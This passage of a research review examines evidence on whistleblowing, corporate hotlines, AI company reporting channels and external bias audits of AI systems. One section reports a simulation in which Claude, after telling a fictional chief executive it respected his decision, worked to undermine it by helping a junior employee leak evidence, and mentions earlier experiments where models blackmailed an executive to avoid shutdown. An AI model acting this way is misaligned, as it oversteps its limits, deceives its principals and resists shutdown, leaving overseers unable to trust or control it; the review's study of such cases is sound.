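Protection did deter some misbehaviour in a further variation, where the replacement was no better than an unproductive employee. Employers with unproductive staff misbehaved in 50% of cases without protection and 32% with it. For employers with productive staff, protection had no statistically clear effect in either variation. Skilled AI researchers are probably closer to the productive employees, since a company loses something when it dismisses them. For them, the Hamburg results support using protection to get more reports, but give little reason to expect employers to behave better.

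### Paying people to report

A government or company can also pay people who report wrongdoing. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, studied this in a laboratory game about lawbreaking that benefits a firm at the public's expense. Financial rewards made participants significantly more likely to blow the whistle. Butler and colleagues found that the rewards did not substantially weaken the motives that come from expecting praise or blame. Weakening other motives is a common worry about such rewards, because people who would have reported out of conscience may start to see reporting as a transaction.

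The prospect of public judgment encouraged whistleblowing when the public knew about the harm the fraud caused, and discouraged it when they didn't. An ignored AI safety test is often like the second case, because the product may not have hurt anyone yet and outsiders may not understand the danger. An employee who reported one could reasonably expect to look disloyal or alarmist, so a confidential channel would be more useful than a public platform.

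The game left out much of what makes whistleblowing difficult. As Mechtenberg and colleagues point out, participants couldn't file false reports, employers couldn't retaliate, and no prosecutor had to decide whether to respond. The experiment is good evidence that money increases reporting, but it can't show whether anybody would believe the reports.

Fining insiders who stay silent may work better than rewarding those who report. Schmolke and Utikal (2016) compared rewards for reporting, fines for failing to report, and a command to report. All three increased whistleblowing, and fines had the strongest effect. A command costs almost nothing, and an AI company could give one by telling its staff that they must report an ignored safety failure. This might also make reporting feel less like a betrayal.

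Schmolke and Utikal also found that people harmed by the misconduct were more likely to report it than people who were unaffected or profited from it. AI company employees who own shares may profit from a launch, so they may be slower to object to it.

Fiorin, in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, found that rewards can reduce reporting. He asked employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance. He randomly varied whether they earned money for reporting an absence and whether they saw examples of the penalties an absent colleague might face. A reward can discourage reporting because some people object to taking money for harming others.

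The results may conflict less than they seem to, because the lawbreaking in Butler and colleagues' game enriched a firm at the public's expense, whereas Fiorin's participants were informing on people they worked with. Reporting that a company ignored a failed test looks more like the first case, unless the employee expects a particular colleague to take the blame. Rewards are therefore probably safer for reports about a company's decision than for reports that single out a junior employee.

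### Whether anyone answers

In the Hamburg game, a report always reached the prosecutor, but real employees often start with an integrity hotline, which is a phone line, web page or email address for reporting misconduct. US law effectively requires listed companies to have an anonymous one for accounting concerns. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, tested whether these hotlines work by sending nearly 250 companies four invented enquiries each, about accounting manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination.

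One company in five had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong website. About 10% of companies didn't respond in time. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), an earlier version of the study, set the deadline at two weeks and gave examples of the obstacles. At one company, the employee who answered the phone said it was the wrong number. She later used caller ID to ring back and offer to take an "anonymous" report. Another company's anonymous email address accepted messages only from identifiable company accounts.

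Soltes couldn't test the hotlines of 19 companies, some of which kept the contact details behind a staff login, so the true share with obstacles may well be higher. He also found that 13% of companies explicitly discouraged anonymous reports. Companies with more regulatory violations in the previous three years were more likely to do this. The predicted rate was 10% for a company with one violation and 17% for a company with three.

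Still, about nine in ten companies replied, which counts against the view that hotlines are only for show. The quality of the replies varied more. The bribery enquiry described a city council member who wanted to use the company's car park for his child's school and could influence later decisions about the company's land use. Most companies asked for more details, but 46 gave a definite answer straight away, split almost evenly between yes and no.

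So an employee with a doubtful case may get permission from one employer and a refusal from another on the same facts. A failed AI safety test could easily be as ambiguous, especially if nobody set a limit beforehand. The answer may also depend on who replies. In the accounting enquiry, which described a supervisor holding back invoices, companies called this serious in 18% of replies signed by a named person and 4% of other replies.

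A company can reply promptly to a report without investigating it. Soltes quotes a manager at ADT, a home security company whose hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year. The manager said nobody adequately investigated them before 2014. More than seven calls over two years could have led the company to one theft scheme, which eventually cost it more than $100,000. He thought a proper investigation of the first allegation might have kept the loss to $7,000.

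The sample contained only large companies, which are more likely to have a dedicated compliance department, so it probably makes hotlines in general look better than they are. Soltes tested phone lines but sent his enquiries only through web forms and email. He also phrased them as questions and didn't follow them up, partly because his university's lawyers worried about liability if a company spent money investigating something that hadn't happened. None of the companies had a real offence to stop. Soltes also didn't randomly assign better hotlines to some companies, so he can't say whether a working hotline prevents misconduct.

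But his method would be easy to copy. He suggests that the authorities should ring a company's hotline before giving the company credit for having one. A regulator could do the same at AI companies and ask about a failed safety test instead of a car park.

### An AI model that helped a whistleblower

Companies now give AI models access to the emails and files where an employee might discover an ignored failure, so a model could discover it first. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes a simulation in which Anthropic researchers tested this.

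Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an internal assistant to a fictional AI safety team at Anthropic. Its instructions included being helpful and honest, and doing "the right thing, even when it's hard". In the scenario, it found conflicting results from a safety test of a forthcoming model. Claude raised the problem with the team and then emailed a simulated version of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who replied that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to proceed. Claude told him it respected his decision. It then tried to alert outside researchers and, when that failed, gave the evidence to a junior employee called Jenny and encouraged and helped her to leak it.

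Anthropic's post about the research called this clearly misaligned behaviour, meaning that it departs from what the developer intends, and said it needed further study and mitigation. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that it was an example of AI out of control, even if the motives were ethical. He also asked who would be accountable for the leak, since nobody had told Claude to leak anything and Jenny got much of her information from Claude.

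Maury Shenk, who runs the AI alignment company Ordinary Wisdom, objected that researchers can set up scenarios like this to get a particular outcome. He added that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to describe AI models as very dangerous. Anthropic had not responded to the Bureau's request for comment by publication.

Shenk is right that the simulation can't predict how often Claude would do this in a real office. Telling a model to do the right thing even when it's hard comes close to inviting disobedience when the boss is apparently hiding a danger. But after the chief executive replied, Claude said it accepted his decision and then worked to undermine it, which would worry an employer whatever the cause. In Lynch's earlier experiments, leading models had acted for a much less admirable reason, blackmailing a fictional executive to avoid being shut down.

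An AI whistleblower has no salary to lose, but in the simulation the risk of retaliation moved to Jenny, who was in a weak position to bear it and was relying on evidence that Claude had given her.

An AI model's false alarms could also be harder to catch than a person's. Many companies may use the same model, and its copies could make similar mistakes, so a report from a second copy would do little to confirm the first.

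### What participants stood to lose

Researchers randomly chose which factories in Gujarat got the new arrangement, so they can say that it caused more honest audits. Mechtenberg and colleagues can make a similar claim about the effect of protection on reporting, and they also had a complete record of undetected misbehaviour. Companies rarely have such a record, so it is hard to tell whether a fall in the wrongdoing they detect means that less occurred.

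But the Hamburg participants had very little to lose. Fifteen points were worth one euro, so an employee's wage was about €2.67. Only three of the 30 rounds counted towards the final payment. Being dismissed cost an employee 27 cents on average, and they had a new employer in the next round. An AI researcher who reports an ignored test could lose a large salary and valuable shares, and might struggle to find another job in a small industry.

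This could bias the results in either direction. People may report more freely when dismissal costs them pennies, but they also have less reason to report when the victim is a stranger who loses a few points. The direction of an effect is therefore more trustworthy than its size. Protection probably does encourage real employees to report, provided they believe it will work, but we can't use the Hamburg figures to estimate how many AI researchers would risk their careers. The stakes in Gujarat were real, since factories could lose their electricity and auditors their licences, but none of those auditors worked for the company they were reporting on.

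## Company records and staff surveys: how often reports are made and acted on

Company records offer non-experimental evidence of what people report when their jobs are at stake. The largest collection belongs to NAVEX, which sells hotlines and software for handling reports. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The median organisation received a record 1.65 reports per 100 employees.

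The median organisation confirmed 44% of its reports. The share of confirmed cases that ended in no action fell to a five-year low. This suggests that companies often investigate and act, but they supplied the figures and judged their own cases.

Companies confirmed only 16% of reports of retaliation. Some of the others probably came from people who would have been disciplined even if they hadn't blown the whistle. But companies investigating themselves have a reason to find that they didn't retaliate, and some retaliation, such as no longer inviting someone to meetings, leaves little evidence.

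The median case took 28 days to close, up from 21 the year before. At that pace, if an engineer reported an ignored test two weeks before a product launch, the investigation would end two weeks after the launch.

Few of these reports resemble a warning about a failed safety test. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses NAVEX's data to analyse nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies. About 55% concerned human resources issues, such as harassment and discrimination. Another 16% concerned business integrity, which includes bribery and falsified records, and 8% concerned workplace safety. Accounting, the original reason for the hotline requirement, made up 0.7%.

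At NAVEX's median rate, an AI developer with 3,000 staff would get about 50 reports a year. If they followed the mix of topics Stubben and Welch found, 27 would concern human resources, and the company would get a report about accounting roughly once every three years. Reports of ignored safety tests might be just as rare, so the total number of reports would be almost no help in judging how the company handles them.

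Hotlines also miss most of what employees report. The Ethics Resource Center (2010), which surveys American employees, found that only three in 100 reports of internal misconduct went to a company hotline. In its 2009 survey, 15% of employees who had reported misconduct felt they had suffered retaliation, most often a cold shoulder or verbal abuse. That is far below the 57–67% in Beri and Baker's sample of notable whistleblowers. The lower figure is probably the better guide to the risk a researcher takes by raising a failed test with a manager, and the higher one to the risk of going to a newspaper.

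### When more reports are a good sign

The number of reports can double just because staff trust the hotline more, so an executive who concludes that the company has twice as many problems may be wrong.

Suppose two companies have 1,000 employees each. At the first, employees come across 30 problems a year and report 60% of them, so the company receives 18 reports. At the second, employees come across 60 problems but report only 10%, so the company receives six reports. The first company receives three times as many reports even though it has half as many problems. If both companies fix every reported problem, 12 problems remain at the first and 54 at the second.

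Consistent with this example, Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports went on to have fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and for lower amounts. Their CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), gives lawsuit figures from an earlier draft of the study. Companies that used their reporting system one standard deviation more had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

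The main alternative explanation is that well-run companies both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, and that the hotline itself contributes little. Some of the draft's other results support this. Companies that used their hotlines heavily were older and more profitable, while those with weaker governance, or accounts with more signs of manipulation, used them less. Soltes similarly found that companies with predicted weaknesses in their internal controls were more likely to discourage anonymous reports. Stubben and Welch adjusted for related differences between companies, but no adjustment can fully account for traits such as a chief executive's honesty.

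Another possibility is that managers use internal reports to hide problems rather than fix them, since fines and lawsuits depend on outsiders finding out. The 2018 draft found no link between hotline use and reports to regulators, but *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting* (Welch, 2020) later reported that companies with busier hotlines had fewer outside complaints to the US workplace safety agency. This could mean that managers dealt with the problems, or that complaints the agency should have received went only to the hotline.

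The companies with more reports were not sued more, which counts against the view that a busy hotline simply indicates a bad company.

Welch also reports that management confirmed secondhand reports 47.7% more often than firsthand ones. If a company confirmed 40% of firsthand reports, for example, it would confirm about 59% of secondhand ones. Compliance officers told him that people tend to check what they've heard before reporting it, and that firsthand reports are more often frivolous or personal. Firsthand reports might also be harder to confirm because more of them concern incidents with no other witness. Either way, an AI company shouldn't dismiss a warning about a failed test just because it came from someone on another team.

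According to NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, an article about the same research, many leadership teams had a stated goal of receiving no reports. A company can easily meet that goal by not telling its staff that the hotline exists.

AI companies could face the same temptation if they published their report counts. Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, a non-profit that campaigns for protections for AI employees, wants them to publish how often staff use internal channels and what happens to the reports, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. The outcomes would be very useful, but a count alone would make the second company in the example look better than the first, unless it came with an anonymous survey asking how many employees had seen a problem and kept quiet.

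### Who exposes fraud, and what follows

Hotline records leave out employees who go straight to a regulator or a journalist. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) instead examines all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and identifies who exposed each one. According to the paper's 2007 draft, employees exposed 19% of the frauds, industry regulators 16% and the media 14%. People whose job was to find fraud exposed only 35% before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that tightened US corporate rules, and slightly more than half afterwards.

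The 19% is the share of exposed frauds that employees exposed. The chance that an employee who knows about a fraud will report it could be far lower, because a case counts as exposed by employees even if 20 of them knew and only one spoke up. The data also exclude frauds that stayed secret and those that a manager quietly ended after an internal report.

Dyck and colleagues had concluded by the 2009 version of their paper that access to information and the prospect of money both make people significantly more likely to blow the whistle. Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) quotes the researchers as saying that employees seem to lose from whistleblowing unless they can bring a *qui tam* suit, which lets a private person sue over fraud against the government and keep part of the money recovered.

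According to the 2007 draft, these rewards influenced detection without increasing frivolous suits. This is more encouraging than the Hamburg experiment, where protection led to many more false reports. The difference may be that a lawsuit takes time, lawyers and evidence, while a student in a laboratory can make a false accusation with a click.

Whistleblowers may also increase the punishment, as the title of ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) suggests. An insider can hand over documents that investigators wouldn't have known to ask for. But insiders may also be more likely to report the worst offences, which would have attracted heavy penalties anyway. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare similar offences with and without a whistleblower, which is difficult because every fraud is somewhat different.

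Wilde, in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017), used US government records of employee whistleblower cases to compare accused companies with a control group. After the accusations, the accused companies significantly reduced their financial misreporting and avoided tax less aggressively. The effect lasted at least two years.

The comparison helps rule out the possibility that all companies were improving at the time, but it does less to rule out bad luck and timing. An employee is more likely to accuse a company in an unusually bad year, and the next year might have looked better anyway. A company might also learn to misreport in ways that are harder to spot. Still, an improvement that lasts two years is hard to explain entirely by one bad year, and it is the closest these records come to evidence that whistleblowing changes a company's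 later decisions.

### What AI staff think of their reporting channels

AI developers rarely publish records like these, so the evidence about their staff comes mostly from interviews and surveys. It is easier to find out whether a company has a written whistleblowing policy. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI linked to a public policy, xAI said it had a private one, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI preferred not to answer.

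*Call on AI Companies*, part of a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former insiders. Many didn't know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One insider felt poorly informed about the procedures and uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected that using the official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal, and a company would struggle to confirm that kind of retaliation.

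These interviews show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. People who agree to talk to a campaign about whistleblowing probably distrust their employer more than their colleagues do. But those most afraid of retaliation may refuse to talk to anyone.

AIWI has designed a broader survey with Coventry University and invites employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer it anonymously. The survey covers what concerns employees could raise, what stops them from doing so, which channels exist and how companies evaluate the concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report.

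AIWI has to confirm that the people answering its anonymous survey really work at these companies. It plans to do this partly by controlling where it recruits them and by asking trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer. Respondents can skip any question, even the one about their employer. This protects them but may make it impossible to compare companies. AIWI says it won't rank companies anyway, so respondents have no reason to flatter or punish their employers.

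The survey also says it will not collect metadata, but elsewhere says it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to catch false responses. A security-minded engineer might notice the contradiction and close the page. If the most cautious employees drop out, the results will make staff look more comfortable about speaking up than they are. The opposite bias is also likely, because people with a grievance have more reason to spend 15 minutes on the questions.

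Asking executives whether staff feel able to raise concerns is a poor substitute for asking the staff. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey of 2,400 executives and employees at companies that use AI, in which 90% of the executives believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns about it. Companies that build AI may be different, but their executives have at least as much reason to think well of their own reporting channels.

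Some staff at AI developers have taken their concerns outside their companies. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report that found significant worries among workers at leading companies. More recently, AIWI counted 16 cases in one year of insiders raising AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. Because this count leaves out concerns that managers resolved, it is limited evidence that staff distrust internal channels.

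### How much power responsible-AI teams have over launches

Much more research covers responsible-AI staff, who work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety inside companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people in the industry. More than 120 of them mention that companies often give this work a lower priority than other AI development. Company leaders frequently resist calls for it when it would cost money or delay a launch.

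Many teams that test for bias work to timetables and budgets that the product team sets. This can leave them time for only a superficial test, so they don't find the failure that might have stopped a release. The teams are also short of staff. Getting support for the work is even harder at start-ups, which may be struggling to survive.

Testing has become more routine. In the early studies, many participants had never tested a system for fairness, and some had instructions to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias. Since 2023, many more participants have described established procedures. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and the interviewees saw a shift towards treating AI ethics as important. This is better evidence than a comparison of two unrelated groups, although people who had left the field because they were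 unhappy with it would presumably have been less positive.

More testing doesn't give testers more authority. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) describes a workshop whose participants wanted work to stop when a review ended in a "no". They proposed a veto at many levels, from individual employees with whistleblower protections to oversight committees, investors and board members. The proposal suggests that participants didn't already have this power. But the workshop was at an event on responsible AI, where support for a veto was probably stronger than it would have been among sales staff.

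Letting every employee veto a launch could also go badly. Most failed tests in the first section's example were false alarms, and if hundreds of employees each had a veto, one mistaken person could stop a launch. Giving the veto to a committee that must hear any employee who asks would avoid this.

The staff have no veto, so they have to persuade managers. Deng and colleagues found that they often appeal to the company's interests, such as its reputation, customer demand or the risk of breaking a regulation. In the shipping model, this means arguing that the expected cost of releasing the product is higher than it looks. This approach may fail when the harm falls on people who aren't customers. Participants in many of the studies also thought that arguments from profit tended to produce superficial compliance.

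Committed leadership seems to encourage responsible practices. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) combined 25 interviews with a survey of more than 300 people in product management. Some responsible practices were up to 14 times more likely with leadership commitment and organisational principles, though 14 is the largest figure for any practice and shouldn't be taken as typical. Uncertainty and a sense that somebody else was responsible discouraged people from acting. The survey can't rule out that conscientious product managers choose to work for companies with committed leaders.

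Researchers at the University of Manchester likewise found, in *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*, that engineers could see the risks but workplace culture kept them from acting. The researchers want regulators to check whether companies follow their safeguards in practice, as well as checking their paperwork.

Contract workers have even less influence. Data annotators, who are often hired through an outside supplier, label the examples that developers use to train and test models. Deng and colleagues found that annotators have few ways to object when their instructions seem biased. A whistleblowing policy may not cover them either. When xAI explained why its policy was private, it said the policy applied only to its own employees.

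All this evidence is weakened by the fact that participants are mostly describing their own importance and their own budgets, and staff in nearly any department would say they needed more of both. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. Only nine studies included anybody from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers worked at Microsoft Research, which might have made them kinder to the industry, but all nine had published studies of this sort and may sympathise with the people they interview.

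Still, so many studies over six years have found the same resistance to delays that the people interviewed are unlikely to have invented it. But nobody can calculate from these studies how often failed tests reached a decision-maker or changed a launch, and most of them concern the wider industry rather than the few companies that build the most capable models.

### How far the fraud findings apply to AI

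Accounting fraud is illegal, and investigators can usually check an accusation against invoices and bank records. An employee who reports an ignored AI safety test is often claiming both that the company released a model that failed the test and that the model is dangerous.

The first claim is much like an accounting complaint. If the company had set a limit of 5% harmful answers and the model gave 8%, an investigator could confirm the claim from the test records and the release date. The fraud studies are a reasonable guide here because the outcome depends on who saw the records and whether they dared to hand them over.

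Honest experts may disagree about the second claim, even with access to all the records. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices represented researchers' views. An employee who reports a danger can't assume that colleagues share the worry. A company could in good faith decline to confirm such a report, so a low confirmation rate would be weaker evidence of a cover-up than it would be for reports of theft.

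Financial rewards for whistleblowers work poorly when no law has been broken. If a whistleblower receives 20% of what the government recovers, a $50 million recovery pays $10 million. But a company that ignored its own safety policy may owe the government nothing, which would leave no reward for a whistleblower who has just lost a job. This is a serious gap because Dyck and colleagues found that money was one of the things that made a difference. Wilde's deterrence result may not apply in these cases either, because companies accused of misreporting or tax avoidance have regulators and tax authorities to fear.

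The gap has narrowed a little. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises California and EU rules for the largest developers on model evaluation, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. When a failed test also breaks one of these rules, the case looks more like fraud.

The findings about fear and knowledge probably transfer best to AI. Beri and Baker looked for lessons for AI in cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, and concluded that a whistleblower programme would work better if it offered money, protection and a way to report anonymously. AI researchers worry about their finances and careers as much as accountants do. But an AI researcher may first have to convince someone that a failed test matters, while an accountant who spots a false entry can usually name the rule it breaks.

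## Bias audits of deployed systems: who published them and what followed

When outsiders test an AI product that is already on sale and publish the results, no employee has to risk their job to reveal them.

### Gender Shades

The best-known audit of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three products that classified faces in photographs as male or female. The products, tested in April and May 2017, came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which called its product Face++.

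The researchers first needed suitable photographs, because about 80% of the people in one existing benchmark and 86% in another had lighter skin. Only 4.4% of the people in the first benchmark, which a US government agency had released, were darker-skinned women. A product could have misclassified all of them and still scored over 95%.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers called the first three types lighter and the last three darker, and they judged sex from names, titles and the photographs themselves. A group's error rate is the share of its faces that the product labelled wrongly. (The paper calls this one minus the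 "positive predictive value", though that term normally means something slightly different.)

| Error rate, 2017 | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The error gap is the difference between a product's error rates for its worst and best groups. For IBM's product, it was 34.4 percentage points (34.7% versus 0.3%). The product got about 94 of the benchmark's roughly 271 darker-skinned women wrong, and made roughly 154 mistakes in total. Darker-skinned women were therefore 21% of the people in the benchmark but accounted for 61% of the mistakes. A customer could not have learned this from the product's overall accuracy of 87.9%.

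Photo quality could have explained some of this, since the European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones. But the South African portraits were of good quality and showed people with a wide range of skin types, and Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in them while making no mistakes about men or lighter-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru didn't claim that skin colour itself caused the errors. The products' training data may also have lacked certain face shapes, or certain ways of presenting as a woman.

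Gebru, one of the two auditors, worked at Microsoft Research at the time, and Microsoft was one of the companies audited. Microsoft had the lowest overall error rate, but the paper describes the method in enough detail for others to repeat the audit.

### Whether publicity fixed the products

The companies received the paper privately on 19 December 2017, with the company names removed. The New York Times reported the findings on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented them at a conference two weeks later. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, in time for her to show its updated results at the conference. Microsoft and Face++ took about 190 days.

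In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies, Amazon and the small face-recognition firm Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| | In the first audit? | Error gap, May 2017 | Error gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points |
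| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points |

Microsoft closed 93% of its gap and IBM about half. The companies nobody had named did much worse in 2018 than Microsoft and Face++, which suggests that being named led companies to improve.

This comparison lacks 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, which might have started out worse and improved just as much as the other three companies. Raji and Buolamwini also chose Amazon because it was promoting its software to police and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, so neither was a random pick. With only five companies, one unusual firm could change the result.

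Publicity probably caused much of the improvement, or at least made it happen sooner. Two facts support this better than the comparison does. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, and all three companies addressed the same neglected fault within seven months of hearing about it, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

IBM's update came only two weeks after the newspaper article, so the work had probably begun earlier. This suggests that the prospect of publicity mattered as much as the headlines. In the shipping model, the private notice raised the chance of exposure to nearly 100% and gave the companies a deadline. Naming several competitors at once may also have helped, because none would want to be the last one with the fault.

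Amazon instead attacked the researchers' methods after they published its audit results. But some of its shareholders cited Gender Shades in a letter asking the company to stop selling face recognition to police.

It's less clear how far the improvement extended beyond the benchmark. On its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, counting only the answers that its software gave with more than 99% confidence. Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM's measure might be fair for a customer who discards the less confident answers, but not for one who uses them all.

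The researchers hadn't shared their photographs with the companies, which made it harder to train a product to pass the audit. But a company could have built a similar set from the paper's description and done well on portraits of politicians without doing equally well on other images, such as blurry pictures of teenagers.

Guessing someone's sex is also a different task from recognising who they are. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms that decide whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. So a company that had fixed the fault reported in Gender Shades could still have sold police a product with a more dangerous fault.

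To reduce bias in face recognition, IBM assembled a more varied dataset of faces from photographs on Flickr, but the people in the photographs had not agreed to this use.

In June 2020, after mass protests in the US over racial injustice, IBM shut down its face-recognition product and left the market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to police until there was a federal law. The audit gave campaigners evidence, but the protests seem a more likely reason for the timing. The 2017 and 2018 error rates are too old to describe face-analysis software on sale today.

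### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits, whereas Gender Shades depended on two researchers choosing to do the work. The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score or recommend people for hiring or promotion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that an employer can't use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to CIO Dive.

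The auditor must be independent and must calculate an impact ratio for each race and sex category. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines the ratio as the tool's selection rate for that category divided by its rate for the most favoured category. In the first section's invented example, a model recommended 60% of men and 54% of women for interview, so the women's impact ratio is 54 ÷ 60 = 0.90.

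With more than two groups, each group's selection rate is compared with the highest rate for any group, even if that group is small. Suppose a tool recommends 200 of 1,000 white applicants, 66 of 300 Asian applicants and 56 of 400 Black applicants.

| | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Asian applicants | 22% | 1.00 |
| White applicants | 20% | 0.91 |
| Black applicants | 14% | 0.64 |

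US employment regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer who publishes a ratio of 0.64 and sends the required notices can keep using the tool.

A good ratio can also be misleading. If a tool passes 96% of men and 92% of women, the ratio is 0.96, yet the tool rejects women at twice the rate. The ratio also doesn't account for who was qualified for the job. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list the reliability of the data and the range of people it covers among the practical problems. Both work for Eticas.ai, a company that sells audit software, so they have first-hand experience of these problems but would also benefit from a larger market for audits.

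*Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found that 18 (under 5%) had posted audit reports and 13 had posted the notices. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so an outsider can't tell whether each of the 373 without a posted audit broke the law or had no covered tool. The paper's title refers to this uncertainty.

A wider search by Gerchick and colleagues (2025) gave broadly similar results. They collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about ten companies in the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue), or about 2%.

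The published audits may also make hiring tools look fairer than they are. An employer who gets a bad ratio can drop the tool, or decide that the law never applied to it, and post nothing. That employer is like the silent firm in Polinsky and Shavell's model, whose customers can't tell whether it got a bad result or never ran a test.

*Auditing Work*, which draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. The law left important terms, including "independent auditor", so vague that auditors, software sellers and employers decided what it meant in practice.

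Even without enforcement, the law led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Whether that helped applicants depends on what replaced the software. Managers who skim CVs themselves may be more biased than the tool was, and employers don't have to audit those managers' decisions.

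In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, up to June 2025. The review described enforcement as "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, where the city's consumer and worker protection agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency has agreed to most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

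The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the agency had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. It adds that applicants often don't know when software is screening them, and they can hardly complain if they don't know. Someone in the employer's recruitment department would know, so the city's best source for undisclosed tools is probably an insider. This makes the faults the Comptroller found in how complaints were handled more serious.

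### Smart Check in Amsterdam

The city of Amsterdam tested its own algorithm, Smart Check, which flagged some applications for welfare benefits as worth investigating. It used 15 pieces of data about each application. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one member of staff then checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

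After early tests found bias, the city revised the algorithm and tried the new version on real applications from April to July 2023. According to a project summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some biases remained in this pilot, including one against women, and ultimately led the city to scrap the system.

The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* says that the first version of the system unfairly targeted migrants and men, while the later one unfairly targeted Dutch nationals and women. One of the city's corrections was to reweight the training data, so that past cases from some groups counted for more and others for less. Reweighting can overcorrect, or it can reduce the disparity in one comparison and increase it in another. The revised version could have passed a test that checked only for the original bias.

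The official register supports only part of this account. It gives the dates of the pilot, an end date of September 2023 and the status "out of use", but no reason why the pilot ended. It still contains the city's earlier analysis, in which the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. Someone who read only the register could reasonably conclude that Amsterdam had dropped a system fairer than its staff.

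MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained more details through a public records request. According to their account, carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the material the city released included several versions of the algorithm and data on how it had assessed real applicants. They published in 2025, nearly two years after Smart Check ended, so their reporting can't have caused the decision to end it.

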